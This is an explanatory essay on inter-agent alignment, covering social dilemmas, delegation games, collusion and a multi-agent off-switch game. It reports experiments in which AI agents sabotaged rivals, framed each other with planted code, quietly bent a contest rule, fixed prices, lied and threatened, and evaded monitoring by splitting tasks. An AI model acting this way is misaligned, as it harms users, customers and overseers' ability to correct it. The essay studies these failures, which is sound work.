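# The inter-agent alignment problem: making cooperation among many agents last and resist exploitation

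## What the problem is and the terms it needs

The inter-agent alignment problem is how to get many agents with different aims, each dependent on what the others do, to produce a joint result that the people affected would accept. The result must also last when some agents try to exploit the rest. The agents may be people, firms, states or AI systems. Economists, biologists and psychologists have studied versions of the problem for decades as free riding, collective action or the tragedy of the commons. AI alignment researchers proposed the newer name in 2022, and it reflects the prospect of AI systems interacting on behalf of different owners.

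Hiring already shows the pattern. As Royle (2026) reports in *CEO of the top-rated hiring platform says the job market is so bad*, job seekers can pay about $20 for a tool that applies to every opening it finds. Recruiters cannot read all the applications, so they use AI to filter them. Applicants who hear nothing back then apply to even more jobs. Daniel Chait, who runs the hiring platform Greenhouse, says each job posted there gets about 254 applicants. According to Greenhouse data in Hindustan Times' *Job applicants are winning the AI arms race against recruiters*, applications per candidate have risen 239% since ChatGPT's release in 2022. Both numbers come from a company that sells remedies for this problem, but independent economists have found related damage.

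*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before AI could write applications, tailoring one took effort that abler workers found more worthwhile, so it signaled ability. Making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised the chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, on bids that ran from $30 to $250. This advantage shrank sharply once anyone could produce a tailored proposal without effort. In a simulated market without the signal, employers hire the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Workers lose 4% of their surplus, while employers come out roughly level because they pay lower wages for the weaker hires. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) finds that the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52% after an AI cover-letter tool was introduced,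 but it uses data from the same platform, so it does not confirm the result in another market.

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from the AI developer Anthropic, describes an experiment in which a group of AI agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. With no other means to coordinate, the agents set up background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests.

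### Agents and principals

An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of aims. A principal is the person or body on whose behalf an agent acts. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "principal" in the same way but tends to reserve "agent" for more autonomous AI systems. The wider sense is more useful here because the incentives that ruin a fishery have the same mathematical structure as those that jam a job queue. One party can hold both roles. For example, a firm is the principal of its pricing software and an agent of its shareholders.

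Single-agent alignment means getting one AI system to do what its principal intends. A tool that sends out a thousand applications overnight because its user asked it to is aligned in this sense. Inter-agent alignment is a property of the result that agents produce together, and sending the thousand applications does not meet that standard.

### The five-agent pool

In a small numerical example of the problem, five agents each start a round with 10 units. Each decides, without seeing the others' choices, whether to put its 10 units into a shared pot or keep them. An organiser doubles the pot and divides it equally among all five, including any that put nothing in.

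If *k* of the other four agents contribute, an agent that also contributes ends the round with 2 × 10 × (*k* + 1) / 5 = 4(*k* + 1) units. An agent that withholds ends with 10 + 4*k* units.

| Other agents who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from withholding | Gain from withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 | 14 | 6 |
| 2 | 12 | 18 | 6 |
| 3 | 16 | 22 | 6 |
| 4 | 20 | 26 | 6 |

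If all five agents contribute, each ends with 20 units. If none does, each ends with 10. If only one withholds, it ends with 26 and the other four end with 16 each. Withholding gains an agent 6 units whatever the others do, because a contribution of 10 becomes 20 in the pot and the contributor gets back only a fifth of that, or 4 units. The other 16 go to the rest of the group.

A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own alone. A round of the pool in which at least one agent contributes is not an equilibrium, because that agent could have had 6 more by withholding. The only equilibrium is for every agent to withhold, since an agent that switched to contributing would then drop from 10 to 4. All five agents would prefer the 20 each that they would get if everyone contributed, but no agent can bring that about alone.

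Situations like this are called social dilemmas. *Social Dilemmas* (1980), a review of the psychological research, defines them as situations in which each individual does better by defecting whatever the others do, but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. For a pool with equal shares, *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* gives the condition as a multiplier greater than 1 and smaller than the number of agents. The pool's multiplier of 2 lies between 1 and 5. With a multiplier of 6, a contribution of 10 would bring its owner 12, so each agent would gain by contributing. With a multiplier below 1, the group would do better if nobody contributed. A larger group also weakens the incentive to contribute. If the multiplier stays at 2 but twenty agents share the pool, a contributor gets back 1 unit of its 10 instead of 4.

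*Action Being Character* points out that a pool of this kind with two players and a multiplier between 1 and 2, such as 1.5, is the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known game of the family. If the multiplier were 2, each player would get back the full 10 it paid in and would gain nothing by withholding. Experimenters use larger versions. *Conducting interactive experiments online* describes a standard design that gives four people 20 points each and multiplies the pot by 1.6, so each point paid in returns 0.4 to its owner, the same rate as in the five-agent pool.

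People in such experiments contribute more than the equilibrium predicts. When players can contribute any fraction of their endowment, *Action Being Character* reports average contributions of between 40% and 60%. The table describes the players' incentives well, but it is a poor forecast of what a group of people will do in one round. A designer would still be unwise to count on the same generosity from firms in a price war or from software tuned for profit.

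### Defection and exploitation

Defection is taking the action that benefits oneself at the expense of the group; in the pool, it is withholding. Exploitation is narrower and means gaining from others' cooperation without returning it, or gaining by manipulating the rules that sustain cooperation. An agent that withholds when everyone else withholds has defected but has exploited nobody, and it may only be protecting itself from ending the round with 4. A lone withholder, which ends the round with 26, has exploited the four others. The difference matters because reassurance may be enough to win back a defector that is protecting itself, but it will not stop an exploiter.

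Anthropic's researchers came across manipulation of the rules without looking for it. They told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, and did not tell them about each other. In several runs with the model Mythos 5, the agents agreed to settle the conflict with a performance contest. The Rust agent looked for measures that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other two agents lost and conceded gracefully, following a rule that looked fair but that the Rust agent had bent.

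### Coordination, cooperation and collusion

Coordination means matching actions. Drivers are safe if they all keep left or all keep right, but not if some do each. Hammond and colleagues tested this with two versions of GPT-3.5, now a very old model. They trained one to make way for emergency vehicles by pulling to the right, as in the United States, and the other by pulling to the left, as in India. Neither model had anything to gain from blocking the ambulance, but together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for versions without this training.

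*Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* defines cooperation as a costly act that benefits another by more than it costs the actor. A contribution to the pool fits this definition because the contributor loses 6 on balance while the others gain 16.

One practical way to tell a coordination problem from a cooperation problem is to imagine that somebody announces a plan to everyone. Hammond and colleagues observe that if the agents share a goal, the announcer has no reason to lie and the others have no reason to depart from the plan, so talking solves the problem. In a cooperation problem like the pool, announcing "let us all contribute" leaves the 6 units unchanged. Anthropic's agents could talk to each other in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but they still all defected at the same moment.

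The jammed queue is harder to classify. Anthropic suggests a forum in which agents agree on protocols, but adds that its success would depend on the agents' prompts and motivations. If the agents flooded the system only because they had no timetable, giving them one would fix the problem. But if an agent can get more of its jobs through by ignoring the timetable, someone has to enforce it. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, and both may well be true.

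Researchers often blur cooperation and coordination. Nandi and Eliott (2025), in *Cooperation as a Black Box*, show that some researchers on multi-agent systems call agents cooperative when they share information, while others reserve the word for agents with the same reward function. Agents that share a reward function have no incentive to exploit one another, so a high score on a "cooperative" benchmark of that sort is evidence of good coordination but almost no evidence of how the same agents would behave in the pool.

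Collusion is cooperation among some agents that harms people outside the group or defeats the purpose of those who deployed them. Anthropic put between three and eight AI sellers in a market where all paid the same wholesale price, and told each to maximise its own profit. When the sellers had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Among the sellers, this is ordinary cooperation, since each gives up customers it could win by undercutting the others, but customers pay higher prices as a result.

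The same thing can happen in the pool. Suppose the organiser pays for the doubling by charging a sixth person, who has no say, up to 50 units a round. The figures in the table do not change, and full contribution is still the best outcome for the five, but it is now the worst for the sixth. Nobody can therefore tell harmful collusion from beneficial cooperation by looking at the agents' payoffs alone. *Institutional AI* (2026) reports that Idowu and colleagues list this "boundary problem" among the open challenges in their survey of measures against collusion.

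### Institutions

An institution is a set of rules, with a means of enforcing them, that changes what agents gain from each action. Some employers, including Anthropic, ask candidates not to send cover letters written entirely by AI. This is a request, and a candidate who ignores it loses nothing unless someone notices. OpenAI accepts at most five applications from one person in six months. This limit is an institution because sending a sixth application in that period gains the candidate nothing. Greenhouse lets each job seeker mark one role a month, across all the employers on its platform, as a "dream job". Royle reports Chait's figure that these candidates are hired at about five times the usual rate. This is encouraging, but candidates may choose jobs that already suit them better, so we can't tell from the figure how much of the effect comes from the rule.

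The simplest institution for the pool is a sanction, a penalty for defecting. If the organiser reliably charges each withholder 7 units, withholding goes from a gain of 6 to a loss of 1, and universal contribution becomes the only equilibrium. Most of the difficulty is in charging reliably, since someone has to see who withheld, collect the charge and be honest about both.

### Two tests and an order of work

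Cooperation is durable if it passes two tests. The first is whether it survives mistakes, lost messages, agents joining or leaving, and changes in the mix of strategies. *Banking on cooperation* describes the evolutionary worry that selfish individuals should outcompete cooperators over time unless cooperators mostly deal with one another. In any round of the pool, a withholder earns 10 units more than a contributor (for example, 26 against 16, or 22 against 12). A newcomer that imitates the most successful member will therefore imitate a withholder, and keep doing so even as everyone's earnings fall towards 10.

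The other test is whether cooperation survives an agent that sets out to exploit it. An arrangement can pass one test and fail the other. If all five agents contribute unconditionally, a lost payment does no lasting harm, but an exploiter can take 26 a round for as long as it likes. If they all stop for good after a single missed payment, a patient exploiter has little to gain, but one technical fault ends the cooperation.

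*Mixed Motive Settings*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's course, argues that developers have financial reasons to build agents that are strategic and hard to exploit rather than simply agreeable. It also describes current language models as too accommodating for harmful social dilemmas to have appeared yet. The price-fixing sellers and jammed queue in Anthropic's experiments suggest that this description is out of date, at least in the laboratory.

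Designing or judging an arrangement involves four steps, in order: finding the weak point, choosing a remedy that acts on it, checking how the remedy affects outsiders, and testing the result before relying on it. In hiring, the weak point is that candidates can send one more application with almost no effort, but an employer has to spend time reading it. A cap on applications acts on that directly. The check on outsiders may reveal a problem, because any remedy that relies on a candidate's record can shut out people who have none. Cui and colleagues found employers already turning to work histories once cover letters stopped being informative. Testing the cap would include paying someone to try to get around it with ten accounts.

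## Why aligning each agent is not enough

The inter-agent alignment problem was named in 2022, in an argument that started from a common division of AI alignment into intent alignment and capability robustness. A system has intent alignment if it tries to do what its principal wants, and capability robustness if it stays competent at this when conditions change. People usually assume that a system with both will have the effects its principal intended. The 2022 argument was that both properties cover only the agent's action. The action's effects also depend on what other agents do, so an agent can mean well, act competently and still contribute to a bad outcome.

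In the five-agent pool, suppose each principal wants as many units as possible. This goal is easy to understand and the calculation is simple, so each agent withholds, and everyone ends with 10 units instead of 20. Making any one of the agents more obedient or more intelligent would not change the result.

Critics mostly accepted that such failures happen, but some doubted that they needed their own category. An agent pursuing a goal among other agents has to account for their strategies, so failing to do so could count as a lack of capability. The failure could also count as a problem of intent alignment, because an agent's preferences affect how readily it cooperates, and developers may be able to shape those preferences even where they can't fully align the agent. This is largely a dispute about labels, since the problem needs work whichever label is right.

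Another objection, with more practical weight, is that people already resolve social dilemmas with contracts and compensation, so a system at least as capable should manage it too. If an aligned system couldn't, it would at least notice the danger and ask its principal for help. A system that ended up in a catastrophe without asking would be either misaligned or strangely incompetent in one area.

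The 2022 reply was that systems can be capable enough to interact but not to coordinate, and that agents trained separately with standard trial-and-error algorithms are already like this. That is true, but it only shows that the problem exists for now. Asking for help has a more lasting limitation, which is that the principal faces the same incentives as its agent. An agent in the pool can warn its principal that all five are on course to get 10 units each, but whatever the other principals decide, the principal gets 6 units more if its agent withholds. Asking helps only if the principals can hold one another to an agreement.

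### Delegation games

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) formalizes these ideas. In a delegation game, each principal hands its decisions to one agent, and the agents play against one another. An agent's payoffs may differ from its principal's. Four measures, each from 0 to 1, describe how well the delegation works.

| Measure | What it captures | Value in the pool if all five withhold |
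|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | How closely an agent's preferences match its principal's | 1 |
| Individual capability | How close an agent comes to its best available payoff, given what the others do | 1 |
| Collective alignment | How closely the agents' preferences match one another's | About 0.11 |
| Collective capability | How far the group gets from its worst equilibrium towards its best possible result | 0 |

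The pool's score of 0.11 measures how similar its members' preferences are, using the version of the formula in Sourbut and colleagues' experiments. They first rescale each agent's payoffs, because multiplying them all by ten or adding a constant doesn't change what the agent prefers. They then measure how far each agent's preferences are from those of an imaginary agent that cares only about the group's average payoff. A score of 1 means that all agents have identical preferences, and a score of 0 means that any gain to some is an equal loss to the rest. Across the pool's 32 possible combinations of choices, one member's payoff has no correlation with another's, yet all five members would be much better off if everyone contributed than if everyone withheld.

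Even when each agent shares its principal's preferences exactly and never makes a mistake, the principals can lose almost everything they could have had. For example, two such agents might play a game in which each principal gets 100 if both agents cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, its principal gets 101 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns an agent's principal 1 more whatever the other agent does, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect. Each principal then gets 1 instead of 100, a loss equal to 98% of the range of payoffs, which runs from 0 to 101. Sourbut and colleagues prove that this percentage can get arbitrarily close to 100%.

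Their main theorem puts an upper limit on what the principals lose on average, compared with the best result they could have had:

Loss ≤ *A* + *r* × [(*w*₀ − *w*ₑ) + (1 − *C*) × (*w*\* − *w*₀)] + *R*

*A* grows as the agents' preferences diverge from those of their principals. The agents' average payoff is *w*\* in the best possible outcome, *w*₀ in the worst equilibrium between players who make no mistakes, and *w*ₑ in the worst equilibrium between players whose mistakes are as large as these agents'. *C* is collective capability, and *r* converts the agents' payoffs into the principals'. *R* corrects for differences in this conversion rate between principals.

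In the pool, the agents are aligned and make no mistakes, so *A* is zero and *w*ₑ equals *w*₀. Their payoffs are the same as their principals', so *r* is 1 and *R* is zero. The limit is therefore (1 − *C*) × (20 − 10). When *C* is 0, this is 10 units, exactly what each principal loses. If a new arrangement raised the average payoff to 15, *C* would be 0.5 and the limit would fall to 5. Better individual alignment cannot lower the limit, because it can only reduce *A*, which is already zero.

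The correction *R* matters because agents can cooperate perfectly and still favour the wrong principal. In an example from the paper, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway worth 6 and a beach road worth 2, and both lose something to congestion if they choose the same road. The cars do best in total by splitting up. Suppose each passenger ranks the outcomes as their car does, but the second passenger is on the way to a hospital and cares ten times as much. The passengers' total is 62 if the second passenger gets the motorway and 26 if the first does. The cars' total is the same either way, so they have no reason to give the second passenger the motorway.

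The theory has limits as a practical tool. It assumes one agent per principal, principals who take no action themselves, and known payoffs. When the researchers estimated the measures from samples of behaviour, alignment was much easier to estimate than capability, because an observer seldom sees the better outcomes that agents failed to reach. In random games with about ten outcomes each, alignment also affected the principals' welfare more than capability did. The researchers attribute this to coordination being easy in small games, so the result is weak evidence about large ones. Collective capability is also only a score. Contracts, reputations and sanctions can all raise it, and the theory gives no basis for choosing among them.

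### Teams of aligned models

The pool fails because its members' interests conflict, but a group can also go wrong when its members share a goal. Shen, Zhu and colleagues found this in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026), where they gave the same work to single AI agents and to teams built from the same model. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, and most of the tests used its Claude models.

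Ten of the 12 tasks asked for a business consultant's proposal. The researchers based each of these on a large enforcement action by a different US federal agency, so each task offered a tempting way to make money that resembled conduct a regulator had already alleged to be unlawful. In the consulting teams, agents acting as managers, specialists and interns emailed each other, and one agent wrote the final proposal. The other two tasks asked for software. One program had to recommend news articles from a collection in which false stories drew more views, and the other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis when treatment cost eight times as much as discharge. A project manager agent divided this work among coding agents, which approved each other's contributions. The researchers ran each consulting task 15 times and each software task 50 times.

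For the software, the study counted views, costs, false stories and missed cases of sepsis. For the proposals, a language model graded business value and adherence to the principles that Anthropic publishes for Claude, so "ethics" in this study means conformity with a developer's own rules.

Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. In one task that Shen and colleagues describe, a regional bank wanted higher profits from consumer lending. The single agent declined to target the most profitable customers, which it called predatory lending, and suggested financial health programmes instead. It scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. The team proposed finding customers in poor postcodes and offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing, along with a compliance plan to limit attention from regulators. It scored 0.8 for business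 and 0.35 for ethics. In the real case behind the task, the lender Countrywide Financial paid $335 million to settle allegations of discrimination.

Refusals explain about 22% of the gap between single agents and teams, since refusing a task earns full marks for ethics. On the original seven-point scale, the single agents' advantage was 2.92 points with refusals and 2.27 without them. The researchers also asked people to rate 74 proposals by what would happen if someone carried them out. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the teams an average of 0.38 and the single agents 0.72. The raters were crowdworkers, not ethicists or lawyers, but they had no reason to share a language model's bias toward cautious phrasing.

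The transcripts suggest how the teams went wrong. Agents assigned to search the web or project revenues did so without considering the purpose of the whole proposal. Agents with broader roles sometimes raised ethical objections, but colleagues ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, a coding agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced algorithm but approved the strategy anyway. Simple forms of extra review didn't close the gap.

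No agent in these teams gained by defecting, so a fine like the one in the pool would have had no defection to deter. The constraint got lost because no agent was responsible for it. A designer would do better to write it into every subtask, or to let an agent that objects stop the work, though there is no evidence yet for either remedy.

Attackers can exploit the same weakness. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The hacking group GTG-1002 had Claude break the campaign into harmless-looking tasks and passed these to other Claude agents. Anthropic's monitoring failed because no single task revealed the campaign. Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, concludes that safety properties often fail to carry over from individual agents to groups.

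Better individual training does sometimes help. When Shen and colleagues repeated the tests with Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic had specifically tested for safety in agentic work, the results differed by task.

| Tasks | Ethics gap with Opus 4.1 | Ethics gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendation | 0.14 | 0.14 |

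On the news task, single agents and teams both behaved better than before, but the gap between them stayed the same. OpenAI's models showed no general gap between single agents and teams. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in teams, and GPT-5-mini often failed to format its emails correctly, which made its teams less effective. Team structure mattered surprisingly little. Across 90 organisations of different shapes and sizes, the share of agents told to ignore ethics had the clearest influence on ethical behaviour.

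These results show that single-agent safety tests can't establish that a team is safe, because nobody could have predicted from such tests that the gap would vanish for hospital patients and persist for newsreaders. The results don't show that teams are worse in general.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

The teams in that study had a common employer. In another experiment, however, Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, so they could not all succeed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each of several models and gave the agents four hours per run.

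With every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, ran programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work, and planted harmful code that looked as if another agent had written it. Some agents restrained themselves, including one that considered revoking the others' access but worried that this might harm "real colleagues".

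Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups by outcome. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to resolve the conflict. The rest never settled. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually settled within two hours, and 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many of the successful runs, the agents realised that the others were following conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. They apologised in notes attached to their code, removed the sabotage and asked for a human to step in.

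Critics of the 2022 argument predicted this last behaviour from a capable, aligned agent, and the figure for Mythos 5 is the best evidence in their favour. However, agents using Mythos models sometimes locked their rivals out before making peace, so greater ability also let them do damage sooner. A truce also counts as a success here even if it fails the principals. When Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute by a performance contest, two of the three abandoned what their users had asked for, and the users had no say. All the agents in a run were also copies of one model, which may make it easier for them to guess each other's motives.

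The experiment is also a poor example of perfectly aligned agents failing together, because presumably no user wanted sabotage, and any agent that resorted to it was itself misbehaving. But a test with one agent and one language would probably not have revealed the misbehavior, because the agent would have had no other agent to fight.

### Corrigible alone, incorrigible together

Asking a human to step in is an example of corrigibility, which means letting people oversee an agent, correct it or switch it off. Theorists study it with the off-switch game, in which an agent can act at once, wait for a human's approval, or switch itself off. An agent that isn't sure what the human wants has a reason to wait, because the human can veto a harmful action. But people make mistakes and may veto a good one.

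*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) derives when an agent will wait for the human to decide. Suppose the agent's estimate of its action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. It will wait as long as μ is between −σ²/2β and σ²/2β, where β measures how erratic the human's decisions are. An agent is therefore less willing to wait when it is more certain of the action's value or when the human's decisions are more erratic.

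They prove that agents that would each wait alone will also wait together if the combined value of two actions is exactly the sum of their separate values. They call this result "knife-edge" because it can fail once the actions interact.

A small calculation with their formula shows why. Let σ be 2 and β be 1, so that an agent waits if it expects its action to be worth no more than 2. Two agents each expect their own action to be worth 1.5, so either would wait if the other were switched off. Suppose there is also a bonus of 1 if both act. If one agent acts, the other expects its action to be worth 2.5, which is over the limit, so it acts too. Both acting without approval is therefore an equilibrium. The agents and the human all receive the same payoff here, so the failure doesn't require a conflict of interest.

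In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues also give an example with rivalry, in which two nations' AI cyberdefense systems detect the same threat. Each system's payoffs are as follows.

| | Other system acts | Other system waits | Other system is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Wait | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A system on its own prefers waiting, which gives it 5, to acting, which gives it 4. If two systems both wait, each gets 6, and neither gains by switching. But if one expects the other to act, it should act too, because acting then gives it 3 and waiting gives it only 2. Both acting is therefore a second equilibrium, with half the payoff of both waiting. If a system is sure that the other will either act or wait, acting is the better choice when the chance of the other acting is above two-thirds by its own estimate.

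Neither system gains by acting if the other waits, so this is not a social dilemma, and reassurance might be enough. But a promise to wait offers little reassurance. A system that intends to act would make the same promise, because it gets 4 if its rival waits and only 3 if its rival acts. Each nation needs a way to check that the other nation's system is waiting.

Agrawal and colleagues call a group incorrigible if at least one equilibrium has an agent that strictly prefers not to wait, even if the group is unlikely to reach that equilibrium. They chose the payoffs in the cyber example for illustration, and they tested no real systems. Their work shows that approving each agent's off switch separately doesn't prove that the group is safe, but it doesn't show how often groups of real agents would override their overseers.

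### Which problem deserves the effort

If both individual alignment and cooperation can fail, researchers have to decide where to spend their time. The AI safety researchers Andrew Critch and Paul Christiano disagreed about this before the 2022 argument appeared. Critch worried that companies deploy AI once it is reliable enough to give their own stakeholders an advantage, even if it is not yet reliable enough for a world that keeps humans safe. Even if no single system turned against its owner, competition would then erode human control over the economy until even the shareholders of successful firms could no longer collect their profits.

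Christiano replied that better single-agent alignment would basically prevent the failures in these stories. The people in them accept poorly aligned systems because those systems are more capable. If aligned systems were just as capable, nobody would have to choose between alignment and capability. He also thought that reasonably aligned AI systems would coordinate much as people do, so work on existing human institutions would generally be worth more than specialised research on, for example, training many AI agents together.

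The two disagreed less than this suggests. Critch agreed that human institutions matter and did not claim that cooperation was sufficient. He worried about a failure to cooperate *on alignment*. The two did not settle how much unreliability delays deployment, partly because companies keep the relevant plans confidential.

Christiano is right that alignment research makes the trade less tempting, which is a good reason to do it. But competition could still do harm even if every agent were aligned. In the pool, the agents are already perfectly aligned, and an agent still gains 6 units by withholding. The bound from delegation games has separate terms for misalignment and failed cooperation. Which term is larger depends on the case, so the theory can't settle which problem should take priority.

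His comparison with people has also held up only partly. Human institutions rely on people differing from one another and having reputations to lose. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started work at the same time gave their branch of the code the same name. Copies that think alike can all make the same mistake, and they can settle on a shared price without discussing it, as the sellers in Anthropic's market did. A new agent also has no record of past behavior that others can hold against it.

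The 2026 essay *Solving coordination won't solve alignment* argues that progress on coordination will not bring alignment with it. Some people hope it will, drawing the opposite conclusion from Critch's concern. They reason that an advanced AI that directs many others will have to solve alignment to keep its workers loyal. The essay replies that the hard problems in alignment are shaping what a new mind wants and overseeing a mind more capable than oneself. An AI that directs copies of itself faces neither, because the copies are no cleverer than it is and ordinary supervision can keep them in line. Independent AI systems can rely on reputations and legal systems, or on tools that people lack, such as cryptographic proof of what code an agent is running. AI systems can therefore get nearly all the gains from coordination without a better understanding of how goals form.

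The essay allows one exception, an AI that builds a successor smarter than itself. Even then, the AI would need the successor to share its goals only if it had stable goals of its own. An AI that simply follows instructions would build the successor without caring whether their goals matched. The essay offers only a tentative guess about which kind of AI is more likely. Its main point is more secure and agrees with Sourbut and colleagues, who prove that any one of their four measures can take any value while the other three stay fixed. Progress on one problem may help with the other, but it can't be relied on to do so.

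Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that the standard way of training agents treats the world as something that doesn't respond. Developers train a model on fixed data, adjust it against a fixed measure of reward, and test it on fixed questions. But after release, people, institutions and other AI systems adapt to the model, and the patterns it learned stop holding. The more aggressively a system exploits a pattern, the more reason others have to change their behaviour.

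One hypothetical scenario is set on a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Three competing AI services make phantom restaurant bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' own systems respond by overbooking, and pricing software treats the bookings as demand and raises prices. Hundreds of people can't get dinner, even though restaurants listed as full have empty tables. Each system has met its objective, and testing on a benchmark of past bookings would not have revealed the problem.

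Trivedi and colleagues conclude that making such systems more capable won't make them cooperative, and they call for training and testing them alongside other agents that adapt. Their conclusion is persuasive for markets, where rivals respond quickly. It is much less certain as a prediction about superintelligence, because the paper offers an argument but no experiment comparing agents trained alone with agents trained alongside others.

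Training a model alongside other agents carries its own risks. Anderson reports that OpenAI's agents deferred to one another when they attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and that OpenAI partly blames their training as subordinate agents. Anthropic trained Claude to withstand hostile agents and to do well in business, and Claude then lied, threatened rivals and formed cartels in a simulated contest between vending-machine businesses. The behaviour disappeared from Opus 4.8 after Anthropic removed that training. Training with other agents teaches a model whatever works against them, and that may well be exploitation.

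## Finding where an existing arrangement can be exploited

Agents that have learned to exploit others will look for weaknesses in any arrangement they join, so its designer needs to find them first. The designer starts by identifying the kind of conflict, then calculates what each agent could gain by defecting, asks who could join the group or pose as a member, and finally checks whether cooperation would survive many rounds among agents that adapt.

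### Classify the conflict

A social dilemma, a stag hunt and a bargaining problem need different remedies, but they can look the same from outside because in each one the agents may miss a result they would all prefer. In the tables below, each cell gives the payoff of the agent choosing the row, then that of the agent choosing the column.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a social dilemma for two agents. These are its usual payoffs:

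| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting raises an agent's payoff by 2 if the other agent cooperates and by 1 if the other defects. Better information about the other's plans would not change that, but a penalty would. With a reliable penalty of 3, defecting yields 2 against a cooperator and −2 against a defector, while cooperating yields 3 and 0, so cooperating is better in both cases.

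The stag hunt takes its name from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. Cutting the payoff for exploiting a cooperator from 5 to 2 produces one:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Defect | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now each agent does best by doing what the other does. Both cooperating and both defecting are equilibria, and an agent should cooperate if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do so. The agents lack confidence in each other. As with the two cyberdefense systems, a promise offers little reassurance, because an agent that plans to defect would make it too. A guarantee from an outsider is more reliable. If it raises a lone cooperator's payoff from 0 to 1.5, cooperating becomes the better choice whatever the other agent does. Both agents then cooperate, so the outsider never has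 to pay. The same guarantee would not fix the Prisoner's Dilemma, where an agent could still gain 2 by exploiting a cooperator.

In a bargaining problem, several outcomes are good for everyone, but the agents disagree about which to choose. Suppose two agents must settle on the same plan:

| | Second agent picks plan A | Second agent picks plan B |
|---|---|---|
| First agent picks plan A | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
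| First agent picks plan B | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Plan A has the higher total, but plan B gives equal shares. Neither agent gains by abandoning a plan once both have chosen it, so there is no defection for a fine to deter. A side payment could help them agree on plan A. If the first agent gives the second 1.5 of the 4 units it gets under plan A, each ends up with 2.5, which both prefer to plan B.

An agent can exploit this arrangement by moving first. If the first agent visibly commits to plan A, the second can only accept a payoff of 1 or get nothing. Repeating the game may not help, since an agent can refuse to agree in one round in the hope of a better share in later ones. The designer should therefore check which agents can commit early and whether the others can anticipate it.

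Changing one rule can move an arrangement from one class to another. Suppose the organiser of the five-agent pool doubles the pot only if all five agents contribute, and otherwise divides it without doubling it. If the other four contribute, an agent now gets 20 by contributing and 18 by withholding. If any of the others withholds, contributing loses it 8. This makes the pool a stag hunt, and nobody needs to collect a fine. But an agent should contribute only if it thinks the chance that all four others will do so is above 80%, which means being about 95% sure of each one. With twenty agents in the pool, it would have to be 99.7% sure of each. An all-or-nothing rule therefore suits small groups whose members know one another. Even in the five-agent pool, a single hostile member can prevent the doubling by withholding, and loses only 2 units by doing so.

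### When separately designed agents meet

The bargaining table has two equilibria, but it doesn't determine which one the agents will reach. Game theorists call this the equilibrium-selection problem. It is worse when different developers built the agents. If one developer trained its agent to maximise the total and the other trained its agent to equalise shares, the first picks plan A, the second picks plan B, and both get nothing, even though each agent is aligned, competent and playing its part in one of the two equilibria.

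*Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that researches conflict between AI systems, applies this to higher stakes. Two AI systems dispute a territory, and one makes a final offer that the other must accept to avoid war. The other might refuse even though war is worse for it than the offer, because a firm policy of rejecting unfair offers stops others from exploiting it. This policy works well when both systems have the same idea of fairness, but starts a war that neither wanted when their ideas differ. Different beliefs can also lead to an unwanted war, for example when one side mistakes the other's real threat for a bluff.

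More intelligence would not necessarily solve this. The systems could try to agree on a rule for dividing gains, but each rule favours one of them, so choosing the rule is another bargaining problem. According to the essay, sensible agents might reason their way to a rule that both can accept, but training probably won't reliably produce such agents, since a system usually learns to deal with the counterparts it met in training.

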